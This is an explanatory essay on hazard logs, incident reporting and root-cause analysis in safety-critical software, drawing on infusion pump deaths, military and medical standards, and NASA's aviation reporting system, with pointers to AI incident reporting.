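# Incident reporting and hazard logging in safety-critical software, and what they offer AI

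## What hazard logs, incident reports and root-cause analyses are

Industries use hazard logs, incident reports and root-cause analyses to record how their products could hurt people or already have. A hazard log is an up-to-date list of a system's known hazards. For each hazard, it records the causes, the risk, the controls and the evidence that the controls work. An incident report describes something that went wrong, or nearly did, and a person or company sends it to someone who can act on it. A root-cause analysis is a structured investigation of why an incident happened, meant to find causes whose removal would prevent a recurrence.

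Aviation and medicine have relied on hazard logs, incident reports and root-cause analyses for decades. Much of the equipment in both fields now runs on safety-critical software, meaning software whose behaviour can injure people or damage property or the environment. Since 2024, the European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that require AI developers to report certain events. These developers compete with one another and have a financial stake in what they disclose. Aviation and medicine have long dealt with a similar problem, which is how much to trust a report from someone who has something to lose.

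### The basic terms

An infusion pump delivers a drug to a patient at a rate that a nurse enters on a keypad. Suppose the nurse means to enter 10 millilitres an hour but types 100, and the pump starts without a warning.

Harm means injury to people, or damage to property or the environment; here it is the overdose's effect on the patient. A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm in combination with other circumstances. The hazard here is that the pump will run at any rate a person enters, and it is present even when everyone types correctly. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, so two identical pumps can have the same hazard but very different risks if one delivers salt water and the other a chemotherapy drug. An incident is an event that caused harm or could have caused it. An incident that could have caused harm but did not is called a near miss, such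 as when the nurse notices the extra zero in time.

An infusion pump can register the wrong rate even when the user types the right one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, describes a software fault called "key bounce" in its *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*, in which the pump reads one keystroke as several. For example, the user enters 10 millilitres an hour and the pump registers 100.

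Near misses matter because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. The ratio surely varies by field, but an industry that studies only its injuries ignores most of its data. People have not yet agreed whether near misses count as AI incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the EU's AI Act bases its definition of an incident mainly on harm that has already happened, while the volunteer-run AI Incident Database also accepts "near harm" events.

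### How the log, the report and the investigation form a loop

Engineers record the hazards they foresee in the hazard log, then add any others that incident reports reveal. Investigators work out what happened in an incident, and engineers use the findings to update the log and the design. A real death involving a pump shows what happens when parts of this process are weak.

On 31 July 2006, a 43-year-old woman at a Canadian cancer clinic received a four-day dose of the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil in four hours. She died on 22 August. The clinic asked the Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada, a non-profit organisation that collects and analyses reports of medication errors, to investigate. Its *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) reconstructs the mistake step by step.

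The doctor's order gave a total dose, 5,250 milligrams over four days, but the pump needed a rate in millilitres per hour. The nurse had to divide the dose by four days, then by 24 hours, then by the concentration of the solution. The nurse left out the division by 24 and got 28.8 instead of 1.2. The wrong answer seemed to match the pharmacy label, which displayed the volume per 24 hours prominently and put the hourly rate in brackets after it. A second nurse, on the way to another task and unable to find a calculator, checked the calculation mentally and on a scrap of paper and agreed with it. The pump had no safeguard against an excessive rate. It also did not display how long the infusion would last at the rate entered, and seeing "4 hours" on the screen might well have been enough for the nurses to notice the error.

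ISMP Canada identified 16 causal factors and concluded that none of them alone would have killed the patient.

A rate far above the prescribed one is a foreseeable hazard, so the hazard log for such a pump should list it, along with a control such as an upper limit for each drug. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) argues that a thorough hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accident, even though engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system. For example, an upper limit would block any rate above it, whether the cause was a miscalculation, a typing slip or a key bounce, even if nobody had thought of all three.

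The people running the system depend on reports for everything else, and here the clinic had little information. ISMP Canada found seven similar overdoses from earlier years, all fatal, but information about them was hard to find or unavailable. Staff believed their own systems were safe because they knew of few serious events. They received little feedback on the incidents they did report, and the clinic had no well-developed way to report near misses.

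One near miss had in fact occurred during the preparation of the same patient's drug. A pharmacist miscalculated, and a technician caught the error when the pharmacist's volume did not match the computer's. ISMP Canada learned of this only while reviewing the death. (Its glossary reserves "near miss" for an event like this one that never reaches the patient, and uses "no harm event" for an error that does reach the patient and causes no injury. Wei and Heim's definition covers both.)

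Even a prompt report can be slow to reach senior managers. A nursing supervisor wrote a report on the evening of the overdose and telephoned the unit's manager. The clinic's electronic system automatically alerted senior managers to incidents that staff had coded as major or critical, but staff coded this one as "moderate", possibly because the patient still felt well. Senior managers heard about it 18 days after the overdose.

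The investigation then led to corrective actions, which are changes that remove a cause it found, together with a check that they worked. The clinic had already taken the 24-hour figure off its labels and begun keeping patients for an hour after the infusion started so that a nurse could make a third check. ISMP Canada went further and recommended redesigning portable pumps so that nobody could program an excessive rate. It compared this to cars that will not go into drive unless the driver has a foot on the brake. In its view, more training and new policies do not produce lasting change by themselves. In a working loop, the pump's hazard log would also record each of these changes as a newly discovered cause or a new control.

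The FDA tried to do the same for the whole industry. Between 2005 and 2009 it received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010) acknowledges that the agency had mostly responded case by case and that the same problems kept returning. After looking across manufacturers, the agency concluded that many of the problems came from deficient design and engineering. It therefore moved to require more design information before a pump could go on sale, and more testing, including tests that reflected where people would use the pump. The agency's *Letter to Infusion Pump Manufacturers* says that some manufacturers had reported the cause of a problem as "unknown", but later root-cause analyses showed that many of these design problems were foreseeable, so the hazards should have been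 in a log before the pumps were sold.

The figure of 56,000 is a count of the reports people sent, so it depends on how many pumps are in use and how willing people are to report, as well as on how dangerous the pumps are. WHO's *Patient safety incident reporting and learning systems* (2020) urges similar caution about incident data in general, and describes the use of such systems for real learning in health care as "still work in progress". Collecting reports seems to be easier than learning from them. Wei and Heim similarly find that, for AI, the steps after reporting (investigation, analysis, and making and monitoring changes) are still immature.

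### Why software needs its own treatment

Safety engineering is older than safety-critical software. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, traces system safety to the American missile programmes of the 1950s and names the hazard as its basic concept (MIT News, *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*). Much of the engineering practice around it developed around machines whose parts wear out. An engineer can run a thousand bearings until they fail, estimate how long the next one will last, replace it early and fit a spare.

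FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) explains that software, unlike hardware, does not wear out, and that the vast majority of its problems come from errors in design and development. Because software is manufactured by exact copying, if one pump has the key bounce fault, every pump with the same version of the program has it too, including any spare. Redundancy therefore does very little against such a fault, although it protects well against a worn bearing.

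The fault can also stay hidden for years after the product goes on sale, because programs follow different sequences of instructions depending on their input, and the faulty sequence may rarely run. It then appears without the advance warning that some failing hardware gives. Testing alone cannot find all such defects, because even a short program can have too many sequences to try. This makes a single incident report about software unusually valuable, as it can reveal a defect present in thousands of machines, whereas a report of a broken bearing may concern only that bearing.

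Software can also cause harm while doing exactly what its designers specified. The cancer clinic's pump was working properly when it delivered 28.8 millilitres an hour, the rate it had been instructed to deliver. Testing against the specification can expose a key bounce, because the device registers something other than what the user entered. But a pump with no upper limit on its rate would pass if the specification didn't require one. Analysts therefore need to ask whether the specification is safe for the people and equipment around the pump, which means looking at the order, the label and the nurse's workload as well as the code. A hazard log can include these concerns, which are usually outside the scope of a bug list.

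A software update can immediately make a hazard log out of date. The FDA attributed 242 of the 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures, and in 192 of those 242 cases (79%), a change made after the product's first release had introduced the defect. That share may not hold for today's products, because the numbers are old and cover only problems serious enough for a recall. But a seemingly trivial change in one part of a program can still cause trouble in a distant part, which is why the FDA advises manufacturers to analyse the effect of every change on the whole system. Updates also complicate investigation, since the version running today may not be the one that was running when the incident happened.

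### Learning and accountability

Organisations collect incident reports for learning, to find out what happened and prevent the next case, or for accountability, to hold someone responsible through penalties or compulsory corrections. Wei and Heim found that systems which attempt both are rare, because the two purposes usually call for opposite designs.

In the pump example, the nurse who miscalculated the dose knows the most about the error. If nurses could lose their job for reporting honestly, they have a reason to say nothing, and the temptation is strongest with a near miss that nobody else saw. Unlike a death, a wrong number corrected in time leaves almost no evidence for others to find.

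The research that Wei and Heim reviewed supports this. Fear of identification and reprisals is a primary reason people do not report incidents, and some of that fear persists even in anonymous systems. It can also change which kinds of incident people report, so the sample of reports may be skewed as well as small.

ISMP Canada investigated the death to learn from it rather than to assign blame. It assumed that nobody had meant to cause harm and that anyone in the same circumstances would have had the same result. The published version blanks out the hospital's name and refers to the nurses as RN #1 and RN #2. This approach produced detailed findings about labels, workloads and pumps, but it offers much less to a relative who wants to know whether anyone should be held responsible for the death.

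Accountability can also reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because having to report breaches deterred companies from careless practices. A purely confidential system does not put comparable pressure on careless companies. Full anonymity also makes it harder to learn from incidents, since investigators cannot go back to an anonymous reporter with questions.

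The usual solution is to run mandatory and voluntary reporting as separate systems. Companies must report deaths and serious injuries to a regulator that can act against them, while individuals can volunteer near misses to a body with no power to punish, as American pilots do under a confidential scheme that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Such voluntary schemes tend to rely on de-identification, which removes anything that would reveal who made a report, and on a safe harbour, a rule that limits the penalties that can follow an honest report or the report's legal use.

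These protections suit an individual who made a mistake. A company risks more than a reprimand. It could face fines and lawsuits, and competitors could learn about its problems. Wei and Heim think AI developers may have the same worry. A company also controls most of the evidence about its own product. When a pump manufacturer gave the cause of a failure as "unknown", it may have investigated and found nothing, not investigated very hard, or preferred not to put the answer in writing. The FDA could not have told which from that word alone, and only later root-cause analyses showed how many of the faults were foreseeable.

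## How a hazard log works, from missile programmes to infusion pumps

Medical software companies keep hazard logs using a method the US military set down for its weapons programmes. The US Department of Defense's *System safety program for systems and associated subsystems and equipment, requirements for* (1969), known as MIL-STD-882, set uniform requirements for safety work on military equipment, including missiles. The department's fifth revision, *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, requires contractors to record every hazard they identify in a "closed-loop" tracking system, along with proof that the controls work and the name of the official who accepted the remaining risk.

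The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) made one numbered change to that text, and a standards catalogue still listed it as current in June 2026. A larger revision may follow, since a presentation by DeLuca (2024) reports 62 gaps in the standard and says the Air Force would prepare an edition F if the department approved one.

Makers of medical devices work to two international standards. ISO 14971, whose third edition dates from 2019, covers risk management for any medical device. It requires a "risk management file" rather than a hazard log, but the file must trace each hazard through its analysis, its controls and the evidence for them, so in practice it serves as one. IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, covers how companies develop and maintain device software, and relies on ISO 14971 for the risk analysis.

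Two English standards require a hazard log by name. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other care organisations that use them. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, both standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018. Care organisations only have to "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 would allow a future version to be binding on care organisations and IT suppliers. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* already states that developers are legally required to comply, which seems to go further than the review. NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* page gave 11 September 2026 as the closing date for a consultation on revising both standards.

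### One entry, field by field

The invented entry below covers a model of infusion pump that will run at any rate a person enters and that hospitals use for 2 million infusions a year. The fields are simplified from those in MIL-STD-882E and the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), the procedure that British military projects follow.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and version | Hazard 14, pump software 3.2 |
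| Hazard | The pump runs at any rate entered, however high |
| Causes | Miscalculated rate; typing slip; key bounce |
| Effect | Overdose, which can kill |
| Initial risk | Wrong dose in 1 infusion in 10,000; harm from 1 wrong dose in 10; 20 harms a year |
| Control | Interlock: the pump refuses any rate above a limit for the chosen drug |
| Verification evidence | Test report on the interlock; trial with nurses on a simulated ward |
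| Residual risk | Wrong dose in 1 infusion in 1,000,000; 0.2 harms a year |
| Owners | Software lead (interlock); hospital pharmacist (drug limits) |
| Risk acceptance | Name, post, date and signed document |
| Status | Closed |

Multiplying the chance of a wrong dose (1 in 10,000) by the chance that a wrong dose does harm (1 in 10) gives 1 harm in 100,000 infusions, or 20 a year across 2 million infusions. Guidance that accompanies ISO 14971 splits probability in the same way, because different controls act on different parts. The interlock makes wrong doses a hundred times rarer, which reduces the total to 0.2 harms a year, or one every five years, but it doesn't change the chance that a wrong dose does harm. A monitor that warned the nurse as the patient deteriorated would reduce that chance without making wrong doses rarer.

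How the engineers word the hazard affects which controls they consider and which causes share an entry. If they had written "nurse types the wrong rate", the natural control would have been better training, and key bounce would have needed a separate entry. Bad wording is also hard to fix later. The Ministry of Defence warns that once an entry has an audit trail, the need to justify every change can make the log very difficult to reorganise.

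A hazard log entry includes a version number because a control may exist in one release of the software and not the next. The Department of Defense requires contractors to tie each entry's controls to specific hardware designs or software releases.

Verification evidence has to show both that the engineers built the control and that it reduces the risk. A test in which the pump rejects every excessive rate shows only that they built it. On a ward, the pharmacist may not have loaded a limit for a new drug, or a nurse in a hurry may pick "other drug" from the menu to get round the limit. The invented entry therefore also lists a trial with nurses.

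Residual risk is the risk left once controls are in place, but people often record it before then. NHS Digital's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2018), on a standard for children's health records, listed seven hazards and judged the residual risk tolerable provided that the controls in the hazard log were successfully implemented. A manager who overlooks that condition will think the work is finished. The Ministry of Defence's procedure guards against this by keeping a hazard open until someone confirms that all actions are complete, though it allows exceptions under strict guidelines.

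The same procedure assigns an owner to each control, but no single owner to the hazard. For example, a pump manufacturer can own the interlock, but only the hospital can keep the drug limits up to date. Only the log's administrator can add, edit or close entries, and everyone else has read-only access. Nobody deletes a hazard, even one that turns out not to be credible. The administrator marks it closed and records why, so that a later investigator can see what people knew and when they stopped treating it as a concern.

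Accepting the risk is a more senior decision than closing the entry. Under MIL-STD-882E, an official with the right authority must accept a known risk before anyone is exposed to it. For the two highest levels of risk, a representative of the users must also formally agree. Under NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, a clinical safety officer is responsible for judging the evidence that the developers or users have reduced or accepted each risk.

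### Scoring the risk

A long log needs some way to rank its entries. Most use a risk matrix, a grid that combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. This is the one in MIL-STD-882E:

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
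| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability, significant and irreversible environmental damage, and losses of $10 million or more. An injury in the lowest category, "negligible", causes no lost workdays. The matrix also has a row, "eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist.

An overdose can kill, so the pump's hazard belongs in the catastrophic column. The likelihood is harder to classify, because the standard describes each level in words, such as an event that will occur "several times" across a fleet. One harm every five years could be "remote", or "occasional" to someone who expects the pumps to stay in use for fifteen years. The standard therefore requires programmes to write down any numerical definitions they use. Suppose the manufacturer defines "probable" as ten or more harms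 a year and "remote" as less than one a year but more than one a century. The hazard then starts as High, at 20 harms a year. The interlock cuts the likelihood a hundredfold, but the risk falls only to Serious because an overdose would be just as deadly.

The score can also depend on whether likelihood is judged for a single item or for the whole fleet, and MIL-STD-882E describes both. If the 2 million infusions come from 20,000 pumps that each last ten years, about one pump in a hundred will harm someone without the interlock. For a single pump that is unlikely but possible, which the standard calls "remote", so the hazard scores as Serious, while for the fleet it scores as High. A company that wanted to avoid a redesign would therefore have a reason to use the single-pump score.

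ISO 14971 contains no official risk matrix, and each manufacturer that wants to sell a pump sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Regulators can question those criteria.

### Choosing the controls

The standards rank controls by how little they depend on people doing the right thing. ISO 14971 has three levels: make the design inherently safe, add protective measures, and provide safety information or training. MIL-STD-882E has five, which for a pump might look like this:

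1. Eliminate the hazard, for example with a pump whose mechanism can only deliver one slow rate.
2. Change the design to make harm rarer or milder, for example by supplying smaller drug reservoirs.
3. Add an engineered safeguard, such as the interlock.
4. Add a warning, such as an alarm or a message that the bag will be empty in four hours.
5. Rely on labels, procedures, training and protective equipment.

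Engineers move down the list only when the better options are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough. For catastrophic and critical hazards, the standard advises against relying on the fifth level alone, and a hazard can never be classed as "eliminated" through training. ISMP Canada reasoned the same way when it recommended redesigning pumps after the fluorouracil death.

The ranking doesn't determine how much protection each risk needs. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the military standard for defining few specific measures for each level of risk, and uses a car-industry standard to supply more.

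### Why nobody can look up a software failure rate

The risk matrix requires a likelihood, and there is usually no good way to estimate one for a software fault. Software has no equivalent of the wear data that engineers collect on bearings, because a program in the same state with the same input does the same thing every time. Suppose the pump misreads a key only if the nurse presses it while the screen is refreshing. How often that happens depends on how nurses type and when the screen refreshes, and records from an older pump don't help because it ran a different program. The Department of Defense concludes that nobody can estimate the failure probability of a single software function from historical data.

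Testing could in principle supply a number. To show with 95% confidence that a pump gives a wrong dose in fewer than 1 infusion in a million, testers would need about 3 million realistic infusions with no wrong doses. That is eighteen months of use by every hospital in the example. Strictly speaking, they would have to start again after each update.

IEC 62304 avoids the problem by assuming that the software will fail. The manufacturer then assesses how badly the failure could hurt someone, taking into account any controls outside the software. Software goes in class A if it cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk, class B if it could cause a non-serious injury, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. The class determines how much work the developers must do. For instance, class B software needs a documented architecture, and class C also needs a detailed design for each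 unit of the program. A separate device that physically limited the flow might lower the class of the pump's software, but another routine in the same program could not, because that routine is also assumed to fail.

For software, MIL-STD-882E replaces likelihood with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. If a fault could kill, the contractor must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests, even if one independent safeguard has time to intervene. The contractor can drop the code analysis only if several independent safeguards cover each hazard. If the contractor leaves out any of the required work, the log must record the software's contribution to risk as High, so a program can't be rated safe merely because nobody has examined it. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask for formal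 acceptance of a High risk.

Neither approach produces a failure rate. More careful development should leave fewer faults in the program, but nobody can convert a code review into a figure such as 1 in a million. The hundredfold reduction is therefore the least reliable number in the pump's entry, because it depends on how new software will behave on wards where it has never been used.

### Reopening the entry

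Suppose the pump goes on sale with its interlock, and hospitals report five harms over the next million infusions. If the entry were right, that many infusions would produce 0.1 harms on average, and the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 13 million. The manufacturer can therefore rule out bad luck and should reopen the entry.

The five reports also make it almost certain that wrong doses are more common than the entry states. At the stated rate, a million infusions would produce only one harm on average even if every wrong dose hurt someone, and the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 270. Either the interlock stops fewer wrong doses than expected, or people were making more mistakes to begin with.

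By the original estimates, a million infusions without the interlock would cause ten harms. The five reported harms don't firmly establish that the interlock helps, because if the true average were still ten, five or fewer would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Hospitals may also have missed or kept quiet about some cases, and if they reported only half, the real total is ten.

The five reports would be much less informative if the log had not included an expected number, or if nobody had counted the infusions. To learn more, the engineers need the pumps' records of how often the interlock refused a rate and how often a nurse chose a drug with no limit. If the records show that most of the overdoses involved "other drug", the engineers could remove that option or give it a low limit.

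In the meantime, the residual risk needs a new score. Five harms per million infusions means ten harms a year, which puts the hazard back at High. The Ministry of Defence expects an update to the log whenever a relevant incident occurs, and under MIL-STD-882E the proper authority must formally accept the revised risk. ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to collect information after a device goes on sale and check whether it changes their earlier estimates.

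### When the log is only paperwork

The main criticism of hazard logs is that companies write them to justify a design they have already finished. By then, entering a lower likelihood for a hazard or adding a line to the training manual is much cheaper than a redesign.

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet, a written argument, drawn largely from the hazard log, that the aircraft were safe to use. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. The safety case left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. In his view, a careful safety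 case would have prevented the loss. Software did not cause the fire, but software makers have had similar trouble. The safety analysis for the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine largely left out software faults, and Boeing's hazard assessment for the 737 MAX fell out of date as the design changed.

The evidence about health software is weaker. Participants in 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 consistently thought compliance with DCB0129 and DCB0160 was not checked well enough, which suggests that a poor log could go unnoticed. Safehand's *What is DCB 0129?* puts a typical set of documents at more than 30,000 words, but Safehand is a consultancy that sells help with writing them, and long documents aren't necessarily bad. The manufacturer also has a conflict of interest, since it writes the log, appoints the clinical safety officer who reviews it, and may lose the sale without it.

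Haddon-Cave wanted the military to keep using safety cases, but to make them shorter and easier to understand, and to have people who knew the aircraft write them in house. Under the Ministry of Defence's current procedure, projects should start the log at the earliest stage and keep a dated journal of entries, which would let an auditor notice if most of the hazards had been logged a month before delivery.

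Outside readers are a further safeguard. The Ministry of Defence opens its logs to safety auditors and regulators, and the Department of Defense requires contractors to give the government access to theirs. In England, DCB0160 requires a hospital to make its own assessment instead of accepting the manufacturer's, and NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements oblige suppliers to provide documents good enough for this. The hospital's assessment is a safeguard only if someone there has the time and knowledge to disagree with the manufacturer.

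All 11 focus groups wanted the English standards to stay mandatory and found no existing alternative that could replace them. Some participants were clinical safety officers, whose jobs depend partly on the standards. NHS England says the standards help identify and reduce clinical risks but gives no figures for harm prevented, so the case for the logs rests more on engineering judgement than on measured results.

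A log can also become evidence against the company that keeps it. The Ministry of Defence tells its projects to keep accurate and complete records partly because the log could come up in legal proceedings. But the same possibility gives a company worried about being sued a reason to leave out an awkward hazard.

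## Confidential reporting in aviation since 1976

American pilots in the early 1970s had a reason to keep quiet about hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could correct a confusing procedure, but it could also suspend the licence of a pilot who admitted to misreading it.

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was flying through cloud towards Dulles airport, outside Washington. The controller cleared the crew for the approach to runway 12 while they were still 44 miles out, without giving a minimum altitude. The captain thought he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, an altitude meant for a later part of the approach. About three minutes later he noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet elsewhere on the chart, discussed it with the crew and again settled on 1,800. The plane hit a mountain at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

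In its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause. It traced that decision to unclear procedures, which had left pilots and controllers with different ideas of each other's responsibilities. The captain apparently believed that a controller watching him on radar would clear him without an altitude limit only if he could safely descend.

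### The earlier near miss

About six weeks before the crash, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The NTSB did not name the airline, but NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) identifies it as United. In January 1974 United had set up an internal programme that let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment, and the crew reported their mistake through it. The captain explained that he had thought the clearance allowed him to descend at once and had overlooked the higher minimum altitude on the chart.

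United asked several other pilots to read the chart, and they all read it correctly, so United saw no need to recommend any change to the FAA. Instead it sent its own crews a notice reminding them to check their minimum altitudes, which safety engineers rank as the weakest kind of control. A United representative also contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles and understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 nautical miles from the airport, but TWA's crew received theirs much farther out.

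United's report had no way to reach other airlines, and NASA's histories present the crash as the result of that gap. But TWA itself had warned the FAA four years earlier, in July 1970, that clearances without a stated altitude were potentially disastrous. The FAA replied that it was studying the problem, sent controllers a cautionary notice that December, and cancelled it the following June. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act in time as a contributing factor. A better reporting system could have told TWA's pilots about United's near miss, but it would have had no power to make the FAA fix the procedure.

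Witnesses also told the NTSB that pilots and controllers withheld reports of unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The witnesses recommended a system that gave immunity to anyone who filed a report.

### Why the reports go to NASA

The FAA started an incident reporting programme in the spring of 1975 and at first collected the reports itself. On an early form, the FAA promised not to take disciplinary action over an incident reported within five days. However, pilots who filled it in were still reporting themselves to the agency that could suspend their licences.

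The FAA soon decided that more people would report if NASA, which had no power to punish them, received and analysed the reports. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976. The FAA grants the immunity, while NASA sets policy and runs the system. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let ASRS analysts hold a continuing job with the FAA or an airline, but the separation is still incomplete because the FAA pays for ASRS.

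### What happens to a report

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) reproduces a report from a private pilot who was flying up the California coast. The pilot called air traffic control at least four times without an answer, then strayed half a mile into controlled airspace at Monterey for about a minute. The pilot admits the mistake and adds that radio reception south of Carmel has been poor for years.

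NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the staff handle a report like this:

1. Anyone involved in aviation can file one, online or by post. Most reporters are pilots, flight attendants, controllers, dispatchers or mechanics. They put their name and contact details on an identification strip at the top of the form.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They categorise it, look for urgent hazards and group it with any other reports of the same event.
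3. Analysts choose some reports for detailed study, and may telephone the reporter to clarify what happened.
4. They remove the identifying details and return the strip, stamped with the date, as the reporter's proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy of the strip and destroys the original report.
5. The detailed reports go into a public database without the names, and NASA publishes extracts from some of them in a monthly newsletter.

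ASRS is therefore confidential but not anonymous, at least until the analysts return the strip. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

If a report reveals a hazard, NASA can alert an organisation able to correct it. After an alert in 2023, the airport in Los Angeles agreed to repaint, enlarge and move an "X" marking a closed area of pavement. But NASA cannot order anyone to act. A controller near New York wrote in a recent report that an instrument approach to Teterboro airport leaves jets exposed to small planes crossing their path, and that controllers had been "screaming about this for years". NASA does not verify reports, so this is one controller's account, but it resembles TWA's experience in 1970.

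ASRS usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In June 2026 it received 11,992 reports and issued 35 alerts, about one for every 340 reports.

NASA credits ASRS with helping to bring about several safety measures, including the 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit at critical stages of a flight. In 1996 it wrote that the system had saved lives "without any doubt", but in an anniversary article thirty years later it acknowledged that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

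### What the immunity covers

The FAA sets out two protections in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Under the first, the FAA will not ask NASA for a report, and a federal regulation bars the FAA from using the report, or anything derived from it, to punish a violation. Accidents and crimes are exceptions. NASA forwards reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, with names still attached.

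The second protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation some other way, such as from radar. The FAA can still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person lacked the necessary qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
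- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The Monterey pilot would probably qualify for the waiver, given a clean record and a prompt report, but a pilot who deliberately took a shortcut through the same airspace would not. The FAA can still record a violation without punishing it, so someone who benefits from the waiver may be unable to use it again for five years. Many controllers come under a separate programme with its own terms.

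The waiver is FAA policy. Unlike the ban on using the reports, it appears in a document that the FAA says does not have the force of law, so pilots are relying partly on the FAA to keep its word. The FAA has a strong interest in doing so if it wants the reports to continue.

The waiver also gives people a selfish reason to report, and a pilot who suspects that radar recorded a violation has the most to gain. ASRS therefore probably receives reports of a larger share of the violations that someone else could have noticed than of those that no one else could. Reporters also choose what to include, and may describe their own bad decisions more kindly than a colleague would. Even so, a self-serving report can contain useful information. The Monterey pilot had an obvious reason to mention the poor radio reception, but the FAA can check the reception without trusting the pilot.

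### Mandatory reports and accident investigations

Voluntary reporting does not replace compulsory reporting. US law requires aircraft operators to notify the NTSB immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if they have also sent a report to NASA. A compulsory system can capture events that a company would rather not disclose, especially when wreckage or injuries make them hard to hide, but it covers only the events its rules define. When United's crew landed safely in October 1974, without injuries or damage, the FAA had no formal system for reporting an unsafe approach procedure.

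ASRS was designed for such cases, but a crew can report a mistake only if they notice it. United's crew did not notice theirs until they looked at the chart again after landing.

An accident investigator can check people's accounts against other evidence. After the TWA crash, the NTSB used the cockpit recording, the flight data, sworn testimony, and correspondence between TWA and the FAA. The correspondence showed that the FAA had known about the confusion for years. If the FAA had investigated the crash alone, it would have been judging its own conduct. The NTSB cannot write aviation rules, but it made 14 recommendations to the FAA after the crash.

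But investigators have to wait for an accident, and by then the people who could best explain it may be dead. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes investigators reasoning backwards from incomplete facts, and survivors who hesitate to admit errors because the consequences could be serious. The NTSB had to infer from the record of the flight what the TWA captain believed, whereas United's captain had explained his own thinking.

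Confidentiality can also keep a serious event out of public view. In December 2022 a United flight went into a steep dive near Maui. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the dive seems to have drawn no comment on social media, although turbulence in the same area had injured 25 people on a Hawaiian Airlines flight that day. All the major US airlines run their own confidential reporting programmes, so people inside a company can know about an event like this without the public hearing of it.

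### What the number of reports cannot show

A count of aviation reports, like the FDA's count of infusion pump reports, cannot measure danger by itself. Suppose a million flights produce 100 near misses and crews report half of them, making 50 reports. If there are 75 reports the next year, there may have been 50% more flights, flying may have become 50% more dangerous, or crews may have reported three-quarters of the near misses instead of half.

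ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 30 times as many in June 2026, though flying has not become 30 times more dangerous. Reporting has become easier, as people can now file online and airlines can automatically send NASA copies of reports from their own programmes. In March 1996, flight attendants, mechanics, military personnel and other smaller groups sent a combined 33 reports, and NASA was trying to persuade more flight attendants and mechanics to take part. In June 2026, flight attendants alone sent 2,022. That increase is far too large for a change in cabin safety to explain, so most of it must come from greater willingness to report.

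A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. ASRS reports dropped by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. If the number of flights fell by more than 39%, reports per flight went up.

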